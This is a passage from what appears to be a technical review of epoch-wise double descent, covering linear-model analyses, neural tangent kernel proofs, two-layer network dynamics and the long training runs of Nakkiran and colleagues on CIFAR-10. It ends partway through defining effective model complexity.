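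Total bias falls throughout, from 4.5 to 2.72, 1.88, 0.56 and finally 0 at the times in the table. Total variance rises throughout, from 0 to 0.59, 2.19, 2.81 and 4.5. The error falls when bias is changing faster and rises when variance is, so the second descent does not require variance to fall.

In this example the second low is slightly worse than the first, but which one is deeper depends on the noise. Let $v = \sigma^2/n$ and let $S$ be a feature's signal. The minimum of a feature's contribution to the error is $Sv/(S+v)$. From its minimum to the end of training, the fast feature's contribution rises by $v^2/(S_{\text{fast}}+v)$. The slow feature's contribution falls by $S_{\text{slow}}^2/(S_{\text{slow}}+v)$ from the start of training to its own minimum. If the speeds are far apart, the second low is deeper whenever this fall is larger than the rise.

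With $v=1$ instead of 2.25, the excess risk reaches a first low of 2.82 at step 27, rises to only 2.88 near step 60, and then drops to 1.69 around step 1,050. A patience of 50 steps would end training during the small bump and return the model from step 27.

If $v$ is below about 0.73, roughly a third of each feature's signal, the bump disappears, because the slow feature always improves faster than the fast one deteriorates. If $v$ is above about 2.2, the error is lower at the first minimum than at the second. Stopping at the first rise misses a better model only when $v$ is between these values.

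### Moving the minima to the same step

The two features reach their best points at different times because their speeds differ. Raising the slow feature's step size from 0.05 to 2.22 gives both the same speed, $\eta_i\sigma_i^2=0.05$. Both curves then reach their minimum at about step 14, where the excess risk is about 2.25, almost a third below the previous best of 3.31.

Proposition 1 of Heckel and Yilmaz generalizes this to any number of features. To make all the curves reach their minimum at a chosen step $T$, set

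$$\eta_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\left(1-\Big(\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma_i^2\theta_i^2+\sigma^2/n}\Big)^{1/T}\right).$$

The proof sets the derivative of $U_i$ to zero and solves for the step size. With these step sizes, the model has learned the fraction $S_i/(S_i+v)$ of each weight by step $T$, so it learns a larger fraction for features with more signal. The minimum of $U_i$ is $S_iv/(S_i+v)$, which doesn't depend on the step size or the time, so no choice of step sizes and stopping time can make the formula's total lower than the sum of these minima. The step sizes in Proposition 1 reach that sum at step $T$.

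The improvement comes from stopping every feature at its own best point. Setting the slow feature's step size to zero would remove the second descent and leave a simple U-shaped error curve, but the minimum error would be 3.38, slightly worse than before.

The formula for the step sizes requires the variance of every feature, the noise level and the true weights $\theta_i$. The true weights are what training is supposed to find, so nobody can apply the formula exactly to a real problem. Heckel and Yilmaz suggest treating the step sizes as settings to tune, which could still recover part of the gain. Such tuning is practical for a few groups of weights, but not for hundreds of separate features. It is also easier here because the features are uncorrelated; otherwise, changing the step size of one weight would affect how the others learn.

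### A simulation with 700 features

Heckel and Yilmaz also compared their formula with simulated training on 700 features. Of these, 600 had standard deviation 1 and true weight 1, and the other 100 had standard deviation 0.1 and true weight 10, so each feature again carried the same signal. They used 4,200 examples and averaged 100 runs of gradient descent.

The formula followed the simulated risk well but slightly underestimated it, and the gap narrowed with 7,000 examples. With a common step size, the learning speeds here differ by a factor of 100, so the proof would require millions of examples per feature. Six examples per feature were enough for a good match, so the formula is evidently useful far outside the conditions the theorem requires.

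The simulation also bears on the rival explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which test error peaks when the effective model complexity reaches the size of the training set. A linear model with 700 weights cannot fit 4,200 noisy labels exactly, however long it trains, so its effective complexity never reaches the size of the training set and the second descent must have another cause. Epoch-wise double descent can therefore occur without the model reaching that threshold. Image classifiers do fit their training sets, so the explanation may still apply to them.

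### When unlearned features act as noise

The formula's small underestimate probably comes from the correlations it ignores. In a finite training set, a fast feature can partly match the signal of a slow feature by chance, just as it can match random noise. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MULTI-SCALE FEATURE LEARNING DYNAMICS*, analysed a linear model in which this effect produces double descent without label noise.

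The calculation uses a teacher-student setup, in which a teacher model computes labels from $d$ inputs of equal strength and a student model learns from those labels. The student receives the same inputs after a fixed matrix has strengthened $p$ directions and weakened the others. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the larger strength to the smaller.

Two averages over new inputs determine the student's error. The alignment $R$ (not the risk here) is the average product of the teacher's and student's outputs, and $Q$ is the average square of the student's output, which serves as a measure of the student's norm. Since the teacher's output has an average square of 1, half the mean squared difference between the two is

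$$\text{error}=\tfrac12(1+Q-2R).$$

The error is 0.5 for an untrained student, which has $R=Q=0$, and 0 for a perfect one, which has $R=Q=1$. Greater alignment lowers the error and a larger norm raises it, so the error can increase while the alignment is still improving.

Pezeshki and colleagues show that, without label noise or a weight penalty, $R$ is the average filter factor over all directions of the training data. They make two approximations to get formulas that don't depend on a particular training set. First, they replace stopping after $t$ steps with a ridge penalty of $1/(\eta t)$, a correspondence which Ali and colleagues studied. Second, they average over random data with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives the right answer but is not rigorous. In the resulting formulas, training time affects a direction of strength $\sigma_i$ only through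 $\eta\sigma_i^2t$.

The main case has $\kappa=100$. Pezeshki and colleagues describe some features as learned 100 times faster than the rest, but the factor is 10,000 because the speed depends on $\sigma_i^2$, not $\sigma_i$.

Their simulation had 100 directions, 70 of them fast, and 150 training examples. While the student has learned nothing about the 30 slow directions, their share of the labels, with a variance of 0.3, looks like noise to the fast directions. For these sizes, the approximate formulas give:

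| Stage | $R$ | $Q$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| First low, fast directions partly learned | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Fast directions fully fitted, slow ones unlearned | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle rows are calculated as if the student had learned nothing yet about the slow directions, which is nearly true when the speeds differ so much. Between these rows the alignment improves from 0.54 to 0.70, but the norm grows faster and the error rises. As the student then learns the slow directions, the apparent noise disappears. Pezeshki and colleagues found that their simulations, averaged over 100 random seeds, closely matched both the exact and the approximate formulas, including double descent at $\kappa=100$.

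In the teacher-student model, learning the slow directions also corrects the fast weights, because their error came from signal that the student had not yet fitted. In Heckel and Yilmaz's formula, by contrast, the error from fitting label noise with the fast feature is permanent, and learning the slow feature only offsets it.

When Pezeshki and colleagues widened the difference in speed by raising $\kappa$ to 100,000, the student practically never learned the slow features, and the error curve looked like ordinary overfitting. A U-shaped curve may therefore be the first part of a double descent that would take impractically long to finish. A weight penalty $\lambda$ can also keep the student from learning the slow features. It adds to $1/(\eta t)$, so the effective penalty never drops below $\lambda$, which may be too strong.

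### Noise confined to the fast directions

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) used a linear model in which all features have the same variance in the population. The learning speeds differ only because the training set is finite, so the examples by chance vary more in some directions than in others. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the distribution of these variances $x$ when the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ are both large. When $n = d$, the variances range from 0 to 4 with an average of 1.

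In this model, label noise affects only directions with above-average variance. If $v$ is now the strength of that noise and $p(x)$ the density of the variances, the expected test error is proportional to

$$\int_{1}^{\infty}\Big[(1-\eta x)^{2t}+\frac{v}{x}\big(1-(1-\eta x)^t\big)^2\Big]p(x)\,dx+\int_0^1(1-\eta x)^{2t}\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Each fast direction has a U-shaped curve. Each slow direction has only the falling bias term, so late training does nothing but good.

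Stephenson and Lee found four kinds of behaviour, depending on the noise and the ratio $d/n$. The error can fall steadily, fall and then rise to a plateau, or go through double descent with either the first or the second minimum lower. Near $d=n$, two noise thresholds separate these cases. Below the lower threshold there is no double descent. Between the two, the second minimum is lower, so stopping at the first is a mistake. Above the upper threshold the error still falls twice, but the first minimum is lower and ordinary early stopping works. The formula of Heckel and Yilmaz gives the same pattern, with thresholds near 0.73 and 2.2 in the two-feature example, so the pattern doesn't depend on keeping noise out of the slow directions.

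When the noise rises past the lower threshold, stopping at the first minimum suddenly gives a worse result. Just below the threshold there is no early minimum, so training continues to the end. Just above it, a shallow dip appears early and training stops there, although the rest of the curve has hardly changed.

Double descent occurs in this model only when $d$ and $n$ are similar, probably because of how the variances are spread. The nonzero variances range from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. With 100 examples per feature, they lie between 0.81 and 1.21, so the model learns all directions at nearly the same speed. With more than four features per example, every direction the model can learn has a variance above 1 and therefore carries noise, so there are no slow, noise-free directions to produce a second descent.

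### Why the models disagree about label noise

All three models attribute the second descent to useful features that the model learns late, after it has overfitted the early ones. None of them requires the peak to coincide with a perfect fit to the training data. They disagree about the noise:

| Model | Why speeds differ | Label noise | Examples and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckel and Yilmaz | Features have different variances | Necessary, equal for all examples | Far more examples |
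| Pezeshki and colleagues | Two sets of features with different strengths | Unnecessary | 150 and 100 in the simulation |
| Stephenson and Lee | Chance variation in the training set | Necessary, only in fast directions | Similar numbers |

Stephenson and Lee report that their model never shows double descent if the noise affects all directions equally. Heckel and Yilmaz assume this kind of noise but get double descent. The results are compatible because new examples differ between the two models.

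In both models, noise causes larger errors in the weights of slow directions. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model, new examples also vary little in those directions, which cancels the effect, so every feature has the same variance term $\sigma^2/n$. In the other model, new examples vary equally in all directions, so the factor $1/x$ in the noise term remains, and noise would add ten times as much error in a direction with $x=0.1$ as in one with $x=1$. If there were noise in every direction, late training would mainly add error in the slow directions, which are also where a second descent would have to come from.

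It is less clear which kind of noise resembles wrong labels in an image collection. Stephenson and Lee argue informally that randomly replaced labels do not affect all directions equally, because the noise is the difference between the random label and the correct one, and so depends on the correct labels. Their argument makes unequal noise plausible but doesn't show that it would be confined to the fast directions. They leave open which noise model is right for deep networks.

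The noise-free result of Pezeshki and colleagues suggests that unlearned features can act as noise, so we might also expect double descent with clean labels. Yet standard image networks have mostly shown it when some labels were wrong. Perhaps unlearned features alone are too weak a source of noise in those networks, but the linear model can't predict how strong they should be.

### Earlier and more general solutions

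Curves of this kind are older than the name. About thirty years before these papers, Chauvin, in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, calculated one for a linear network that learns to remove noise from its input. The noise was in the inputs, the target outputs were clean, and the validation inputs were noisier than the training inputs. For a component with signal strength $\lambda_i$ and weight $\alpha_i$, the validation error is

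$$\lambda_i(1-\alpha_i)^2+\nu'\alpha_i^2 ,$$

where $\nu'$ is the noise in the validation inputs. Training moves $\alpha_i$ towards $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the smaller noise in the training inputs.

Chauvin worked through an example with two components of strengths 17 and 1.7, $\nu=2$ and $\nu'=10$. The strong component started with a weight of zero, and the weak component's starting weight varied. With starting weights from 0 to 0.4, the error had a single minimum. With 0.6 and 0.8, it fell, rose and fell again. At 0.8, the formula gives a first low of about 11.6, a peak just above 12 and a final value of about 10.8.

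The second descent in this example occurs because the weak component starts with too large a weight, which training slowly shrinks while the strong component is already overfitting. Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal Evolution of Generalization During Learning in Linear Networks*, found that, under certain simple assumptions, sufficiently small initial weights guarantee a single minimum. The multiple minima that Prechelt cited from their work arise in other situations, where the minima can differ in depth and long plateaus can appear. The later models start from zero and still produce double descent, so large initial weights are not the only possible cause.

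Chauvin knew of no earlier report of several minima and suspected that others had missed them because they appear so late, after the training error has settled. In simulations, linear and nonlinear networks trained to assign phonemes to spectrograms showed several minima, but only when training continued far beyond the usual length. In rare cases, a late minimum was deeper than the first. The paper gives no detailed results for these simulations.

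Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, gave a more general solution. They studied the random feature model, a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns and the first keeps its random initial weights. In the limit of very large systems, they calculated the training and test error at every moment of gradient flow. They used one set of formulas to track how double and triple descent along model size develop during training, and they also found repeated descents over training time. The model is closer to a neural network than plain linear regression is, but its features still don't change during training.

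### Unequal scales can also add peaks along model size

Differences of scale in the data can have an effect that does not depend on training time. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, studied training sets that combine several groups of examples with inputs of different scales, as when two hospitals record the same measurements in different units. Their model multiplies the inputs by a fixed random matrix with $m$ rows and fits $m$ output weights. They solved directly for the fully trained weights, using ridge regression with a penalty that shrinks to zero, instead of following the weights through training.

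With two groups, the error has the familiar peak at $m=n$, where the model can just fit all the examples. If one group's inputs are much smaller than the other's, a second peak appears near $m=n_1$, the number of examples in the group with the larger inputs. At that size the model can just fit that group, which dominates the loss. This peak rises as the smaller inputs shrink, and shrinking them by a factor of 10 raises the error for the larger-input group at the peak about tenfold.

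Additional groups add peaks if their scales are far enough apart and the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. In a simulation with noiseless labels, four groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples produced peaks near $m=50$, 150, 350 and 600, the running totals of the group sizes. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also found the extra peak with inputs from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST (handwritten digits), although the labels still came from an artificial linear rule.

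These peaks occur at the sizes at which a model can just fit part of its data, which is consistent with an explanation based on complexity. Finding very different scales in a dataset is therefore not enough to show that differences in learning speed caused a peak in its error curve. Heckel and Yilmaz vary the scale between features, whereas here it varies between groups of examples. Neither analysis covers changes in both model size and training time.

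### What linear models leave out

In all these models, the directions and their learning speeds are fixed from the start, but a neural network changes its internal features as it trains, so a direction that is slow at first may become fast later. A network also has no obvious list of features whose variances and true weights researchers could read off. The linear results show that unequal speeds can cause epoch-wise double descent, but they don't show which parts of a real network are fast or slow. Researchers have to find that out by measuring the network or changing its step sizes.

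The formulas also describe squared error, while most of the experiments count misclassified images. A model's squared error can rise because its outputs grow too large, even if the highest output still belongs to the correct class. The size of a predicted rise is therefore a poor guide to how many more images a classifier would get wrong.

In linear models with squared loss, fitting the fast directions well also never prevents progress in the slow ones. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that it might in a case outside their analysis, where the fast features alone bring a network's training loss close to zero. The remaining loss may then be too small to drive much learning of the slow features, and the second descent could take a very large number of epochs or never happen.

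## Proofs for two-layer networks

Some proofs about neural networks assume a network so wide that its features hardly change during training, which makes it behave much like a linear model. Others let the features change but rely on simpler data, special starting weights or approximations from physics.

### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Let $\theta_0$ be a network's starting weights and $f(\theta)$ the list of its predictions for the $n$ training examples. Near the starting point,

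$$f(\theta)\approx f(\theta_0)+J(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Each row of $J$ is the gradient of one prediction with respect to all the weights. The approximate network is still a nonlinear function of its input, but it is linear in its weights. Let $r_t=f(\theta_t)-y$ be the errors after $t$ steps. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors then gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta K)\,r_t,\qquad K=JJ^\top .$$

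The entry of $K$ for two examples is the inner product of their gradients. It measures how much a step that changes the prediction for one example also changes the prediction for the other. This measure of similarity is called the neural tangent kernel.

If $K$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $s_i$, each step multiplies the error along $u_i$ by $1-\eta s_i$. After $t$ steps, the network has learned a fraction $1-(1-\eta s_i)^t$ of the component along $u_i$, the same filter factor as in linear regression. But $u_i$ is now a pattern of labels across the training examples rather than a direction among the input features.

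Suppose two images are similar, and $K$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.84 elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 1.84 for the pattern in which the two errors are equal and 0.16 for the pattern in which they are opposite. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common more than 11 times faster than it learns the difference between them.

The approximation is accurate only while $J$ stays nearly constant. Width helps keep it so by spreading the change over many units. In a network with $m$ hidden units whose output carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$, changing a prediction by 1 takes a total weight movement that doesn't grow with $m$, so each unit's weights move by only about $1/\sqrt m$. The starting weights don't shrink in the same way, so the relative change vanishes as $m$ grows. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In it, the learning speeds depend on the inputs, the architecture and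 the starting weights, but not on the labels.

### Why wrong labels take longer to fit

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, used these differences in speed to prove that early stopping can protect a network from wrong labels. They assume that the inputs form $K_c$ tight clusters of roughly equal size. Each cluster belongs to one class, though a class may contain several clusters. The class labels are numbers between $-1$ and 1, at least $\delta$ apart. Up to a fraction $q$ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong, and the errors need not be random.

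Consider 100 nearly identical images, 90 with the correct label 1 and ten with the wrong label $-1$. Their labels average 0.8. The network can learn this shared value quickly because the gradients for all 100 images are almost the same. Fitting both the correct and wrong labels is slow because it requires very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Early in training, the network therefore predicts about 0.8 for every image. This is closer to 1 than to $-1$, so it classifies even the ten mislabelled images correctly.

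The theorem requires $q\le\delta/8$. Since labels lie between $-1$ and 1, wrong labels can shift a cluster's average by at most $2q$, which is at most $\delta/4$. A shift of $\delta/2$ could move the prediction to another class, so the bound leaves some room for the linear approximation's errors. If training stops at the right step, the network assigns the correct class to every input within the clusters, with high probability over its starting weights.

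With two classes at $-1$ and 1, the theorem allows up to a quarter of the labels to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the limit falls to about 2.8%. In practice, networks seem to tolerate many more wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits after replacing half the labels at random, and with early stopping it recovered the true labels of nearly all the training images. Part of the gap between theorem and experiment probably comes from placing all the classes on a single line, which forces their labels closer together as the number of classes grows.

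The required width depends on the number of clusters and how distinct they are, but not on the number of examples. For well-separated clusters, it grows as a power of $K_c$ with an exponent between 2 and 4. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained, that the activation function is smooth, and that the clusters are very tight.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on how far the weights must move to fit a wrong label. If two inputs are $\varepsilon$ apart and their labels differ by $\delta$, the weights must move a distance at least proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon$, apart from a small correction. This complements the ball argument from linear models, which only limits how far the weights can move in a given time.

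Li and colleagues also checked whether a real network has a few fast directions and many slow ones. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values of $J$ exceeded a tenth of the largest. Learning speed depends on the square of the singular value, so the linear approximation implies that the network learns the remaining patterns at least 100 times more slowly than the fastest one. The distribution of singular values looked similar before and after training.

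The theorem supports stopping before the network fits the wrong labels, but it doesn't cover training after the stopping time, when the test error could keep rising or fall again.

### A kernel for each layer

Heckel and Yilmaz trained both layers of a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\max(0,\,w_j^\top x).$$

The first-layer weights start as normal random numbers with standard deviation $\omega$, and each second-layer weight starts at either $\nu$ or $-\nu$. For a very wide network, the neural tangent kernel is then

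$$K=\nu^2K_1+\omega^2K_2,$$

with one part for each layer. For inputs of length 1 whose inner product is $\rho$,

$$K_1=\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}\Big),\qquad K_2=K_1+\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2\pi}.$$

Each layer's starting scale determines how fast the *other* layer learns. The gradient for a first-layer weight contains the second-layer weight $v_j$, so it grows with $\nu$. The gradient for a second-layer weight is the output of a hidden unit, so it grows with $\omega$.

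With both scales at 1 and $\rho=0.9$, these formulas give the similarity of 0.84 in the earlier example. With the second-layer kernel alone, the network would learn the shared pattern 21 times as fast as the difference between the two labels, compared with about 8 times as fast with the first-layer kernel alone. So the second layer contributes more to the spread of learning speeds, at least for these two inputs.

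Theorem 2 of Heckel and Yilmaz bounds the risk after $t$ steps, for a loss between 0 and 1 such as a capped absolute error:

$$R_t\le\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\langle u_i,y\rangle^2(1-\eta s_i)^{2t}}}_{\text{fitting}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\langle u_i,y\rangle^2\frac{\big(1-(1-\eta s_i)^t\big)^2}{s_i}}}_{\text{complexity}}+O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The number $\langle u_i,y\rangle$ is the amount of pattern $u_i$ in the labels. The fitting term is the remaining training error, which falls during training. The complexity term is the distance the weights have moved in the linear approximation, divided by $\sqrt n$, and it rises.

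The proof gets the complexity term by bounding the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks whose weights lie within that distance of the starting point. Rademacher complexity measures how well networks in the set can match random signs assigned to the training examples. Fitting a slow pattern adds more to the complexity term than fitting a fast one, because the weights have to move farther to produce the same change in the predictions.

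Heckel and Yilmaz interpret the bound as a superposition of $n$ U-shaped bias-variance curves, like their formula for linear regression, but the resemblance is looser than that. The bound isn't a sum of separate curves, because the square roots cover whole sums. The complexity term also isn't a variance, since it rises even when every label is correct.

More importantly, an upper bound can have two minima when the risk has only one, or one when the risk has two. This theorem therefore can't establish the shape of the risk curve, although a linear formula that closely approximates the risk can.

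The bound is also too large to be informative when there is a lot of label noise. The theorem requires $\nu+\omega\le1$, so the average eigenvalue of $K$, which is $(\nu^2+\omega^2)/2$, is at most ½, and the average of $1/s_i$ is at least 2. Suppose the labels are $-1$ and 1 and a random 20% of them flip. The flips have a variance of 0.64 per label, so at the end of training the quantity under the second square root averages at least $0.64\times2=1.28$. The bound then typically exceeds 1, the largest possible risk.

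The theorem also requires the network's width to grow like $n^{10}/\alpha^{15}$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. For 100 examples, the factor $n^{10}$ alone is $10^{20}$, and for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 it is about $10^{47}$. Heckel and Yilmaz say the exponents can be improved, but even a much smaller width would leave the network in the lazy regime, where its features hardly change.

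### Double descent in a simulation without noise

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrated the theorem by training such a network on noiseless labels from a linear rule. The variances of the input features decreased geometrically. With $\omega=\nu=1$ and a step size of $8\times10^{-5}$ for both layers, the test error fell, rose and fell again. When they lowered the second layer's step size to $10^{-6}$, the double descent disappeared and the best test error improved.

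They also measured how much each layer contributed to the singular values of $J$. In the run with double descent, most of the large values belonged mainly to the second layer, so that layer learned faster. This fits their explanation that the layers reach their best points at different times. Starting the first layer at a smaller scale also removed the double descent, as expected if $\omega$ controls the speed of the second layer.

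In the linear approximation, giving the two layers separate step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ changes $\eta K$ to $\eta_1\nu^2K_1+\eta_2\omega^2K_2$. Reducing $\eta_2$ by a factor of 80 therefore slows the second layer as much as reducing $\omega$ by a factor of about 9.

However, changing the ratio of the step sizes can change the final solution as well as the timing, because the combined kernel determines which solution training approaches when many fit the training data exactly. The lower test error could therefore come partly from a better final solution and not only from bringing the layers' best points closer together in time. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the linear regression model with far more examples than features, where the final solution is the same for any stable step sizes.

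The theorem does not cover the simulation, because the theorem assumes a single step size for both layers and $\omega=\nu=1$ violates its condition on the starting scales.

The rise without label noise also needs explaining. The linear formula of Heckel and Yilmaz has no variance term without label noise, so it would predict a steady fall. One possible cause is signal that the network hasn't learned yet, which Pezeshki and colleagues showed can act as noise in a linear model. Another is the network's random initial output, which the theorem requires to be small but which may not be at these scales. The simulation shows that epoch-wise double descent can occur in a two-layer network with clean labels, but it doesn't separate these causes.

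### When the labels affect learning speeds

Outside the lazy regime, the labels can change how fast a network learns. In *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, Olmin and Lindsten (2024) studied a simple case, a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

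With suitable starting weights, the network splits into independent directions. In each direction the total weight is a product $z=ab$ of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs in that direction and $\mu$ their covariance with the labels. If both layers start with equal weights and have step size $\eta$, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=2\eta z(\mu-sz).$$

The factor $2z$, which is absent in a single-layer model, makes the two-layer network start slowly when $z$ is small and speed up as $z$ grows. Both models end at $z=\mu/s$.

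With $s=1$, a starting weight of 0.01 and $\eta=0.005$, the two-layer network learns half the final weight by time 221 when $\mu=2.5$. When $\mu=5$, it does so by time 124, even though the final weight is twice as large. The single-layer model takes until about time 138 in both cases. A two-layer network can therefore learn two features with equal variance at different speeds if one predicts the labels more strongly.

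Olmin and Lindsten approximate the test error as a sum of curves, one per direction, and show that no single curve can have two descents. They also show that if two curves with minima at different times add up to a double descent, at least one of them must have an inflection point between those times. Otherwise both curves would bend upwards throughout the interval, and so would their sum, which could then have only one minimum.

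In a single-layer model, double descent can happen only if the rise in the first curve levels off before the second curve reaches its minimum. If the weights start at zero and noise accounts for half of each fitted weight, the first direction must have at least twice the variance of the second. If noise instead accounts for 80% of the second weight, the variance ratio must be at least 6.2. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

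Double descent can arise in another way in a two-layer network, because the second curve may start with a plateau. The first curve can reach its minimum, and the network can begin to overfit in the first direction, when it has hardly begun to learn the second.

In simulations with ten weights, Olmin and Lindsten found double descent in both kinds of model when they increased the input variance for one group of weights. Increasing the inputs' covariance with the labels produced double descent only when both layers were learning. They had to use several copies of one weight because large differences in speed otherwise let a single curve dominate and hide the double descent.

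These results extend the explanation by Heckel and Yilmaz to a network with two trained layers, but not yet to one that learns new nonlinear features. The calculation assumes that the directions stay independent, which requires special starting weights and a match between the directions of the inputs and those of their covariance with the labels. It also assumes that there are enough training inputs to represent the distribution well.

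### Learning first and overfitting later

Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues proved in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) that a nonlinear network can fit correct labels before wrong ones outside the lazy regime too. In their setup, each input has two patches, one with a signal that identifies the true class and one with random noise. All examples in a class share the same signal, so many examples push the weights towards it, while each noise patch appears in only one training example.

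In the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. The loss on correctly labelled examples then shrinks, and the mislabelled ones have more influence on the gradient. The network fits the labels of some of them by memorizing their noise patches. At a later time when the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flipping rates. If training instead stops at the end of the first stage, the test error is exponentially small in $d/n$, where $d$ is the size of a patch.

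That late error depends partly on an unusual choice of test data. The test inputs contain noise patches from the training set with fresh noise added, so memorizing a patch directly causes mistakes. The proof also assumes that only the first layer is trained and that $d$ grows at least as fast as $n^2$. It gives a reason for the first rise in test error but not for a second fall.

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses the training of both layers over much longer times. The network averages the outputs of $m$ hidden units, each multiplied by a second-layer weight $a_i$. The labels depend on a single hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of first-layer weights.

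If the second-layer weights start at a size that doesn't depend on $m$, the network learns first and overfits later. During an initial period whose length doesn't grow with $m$, the first layer turns towards the hidden direction, and training and test errors fall together. Then, over a time of order $m$, the second-layer weights grow, the training error approaches zero and the test error rises. The first layer also loses most of its alignment with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

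Overfitting takes so long because the network needs large second-layer weights to fit noise. A classical theorem by Bartlett shows that its ability to fit noise is at most a constant times the average size of these weights, divided by $\sqrt m$ in this setting, so the weights must grow to order $\sqrt m$ before the network can fit all the noisy labels. If they start at that size, training begins in the lazy regime. The network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target, then fits noise without learning the hidden direction.

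Most of this analysis relies on a Gaussian approximation from statistical physics, but its predictions closely match simulations of real two-layer networks. The rigorous part proves only that the gap between test and training error stays small until a time of order $m^{1/4}$. For $m=10{,}000$, this time is of order 10, whereas the approximation predicts overfitting at a time of order 10,000.

The test error in this model has no second descent, even though the network learns much faster than it overfits. The slow process only lets the network fit noise, and nothing useful is left to learn afterwards. A difference in speed is therefore not enough to produce double descent. The model does not obviously support the complexity-based account either. The second-layer weights stop growing at about the size needed to fit the labels, so the network never reaches a later phase with much larger weights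 in which its error might fall again.

*A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) also uses fast and slow variables, but to offer a plausible explanation of the second descent.

Feature unlearning can also occur without overfitting. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a similar network trained on new examples at every step, so it could not memorize a fixed training set. In the limit of a very wide network, the first layer's alignment changes quickly and the second-layer weights change slowly. The alignment may then last or gradually disappear, depending on the data and the starting weights. Larger starting weights in the second layer make unlearning less likely.

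The equations for the wide limit amount to gradient descent on the test error, so the test error cannot rise even while the first layer is losing its alignment. Measuring the loss of a feature in a network is therefore not enough to explain a rise in its test error.

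## Training runs that record the test error over thousands of epochs

Linear and two-layer models can produce a second descent in calculations, but their assumptions don't describe a practical image classifier. To see how such a classifier behaves, researchers have to train it far longer than usual and measure its test error throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for several architectures and different amounts of label noise, and many later experiments start from their results.

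### The networks and their training

Most of the runs used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. One kind was ResNet18, whose successive blocks of layers have $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters ($k=64$ in the standard version). The other was a plain five-layer network, which has four convolutional layers with these same filter counts and a final layer that combines their outputs. With $k=64$, the five-layer network has about 1.56 million weights and can exceed 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

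The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million updates, at a constant step size of 0.0001. They used Adam, an optimizer that scales the updates separately for each weight. Most of the five-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent for 500,000 updates, or about 1,280 epochs. Their step size started at 0.1 and fell as the inverse square root of the number of updates, to about 0.003.

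Nakkiran and colleagues used no weight decay or dropout unless they were studying the effects of these methods. Many runs used data augmentation, and a mislabelled photograph kept its wrong label in every cropped or mirrored version. They used both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Between 0 and 20% of the training labels were wrong, and they almost always measured test error against the correct labels.

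### How the curve changes with the size of the network

The three curve shapes on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong reflect how well each network could fit its training set. The smallest ResNets never came close to fitting it, and their test error fell steadily. Medium-sized ResNets only just reached a training error near zero by the end, and their test error followed a U, falling and then rising. In the large ResNets, which showed double descent, the test error fell, rose to a peak around the time the network came to fit nearly all the training labels, and then fell again.

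The U-shaped test error curve of a medium-sized network may be the first part of the longer double-descent curve, because the network's training ends at about the stage of fitting where a large network's test error begins to fall again.

The effect does not depend on Adam. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained ResNet18 with stochastic gradient descent, both plain and with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. They combined each of the three optimizers with three step-size schedules: a constant step size, inverse-square-root decay, and a rule that cuts the step size when the training loss stops improving. Epoch-wise double descent appeared in all nine combinations.

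### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peaks along model size and along training time with a single quantity. Let $T$ be a training procedure that takes a set $S$ of $n$ labelled examples from a distribution $\mathcal D$ and returns a classifier $T(S)$. Its effective model complexity, or EMC, is the largest number of examples that it can fit with an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$:

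$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\big\{n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

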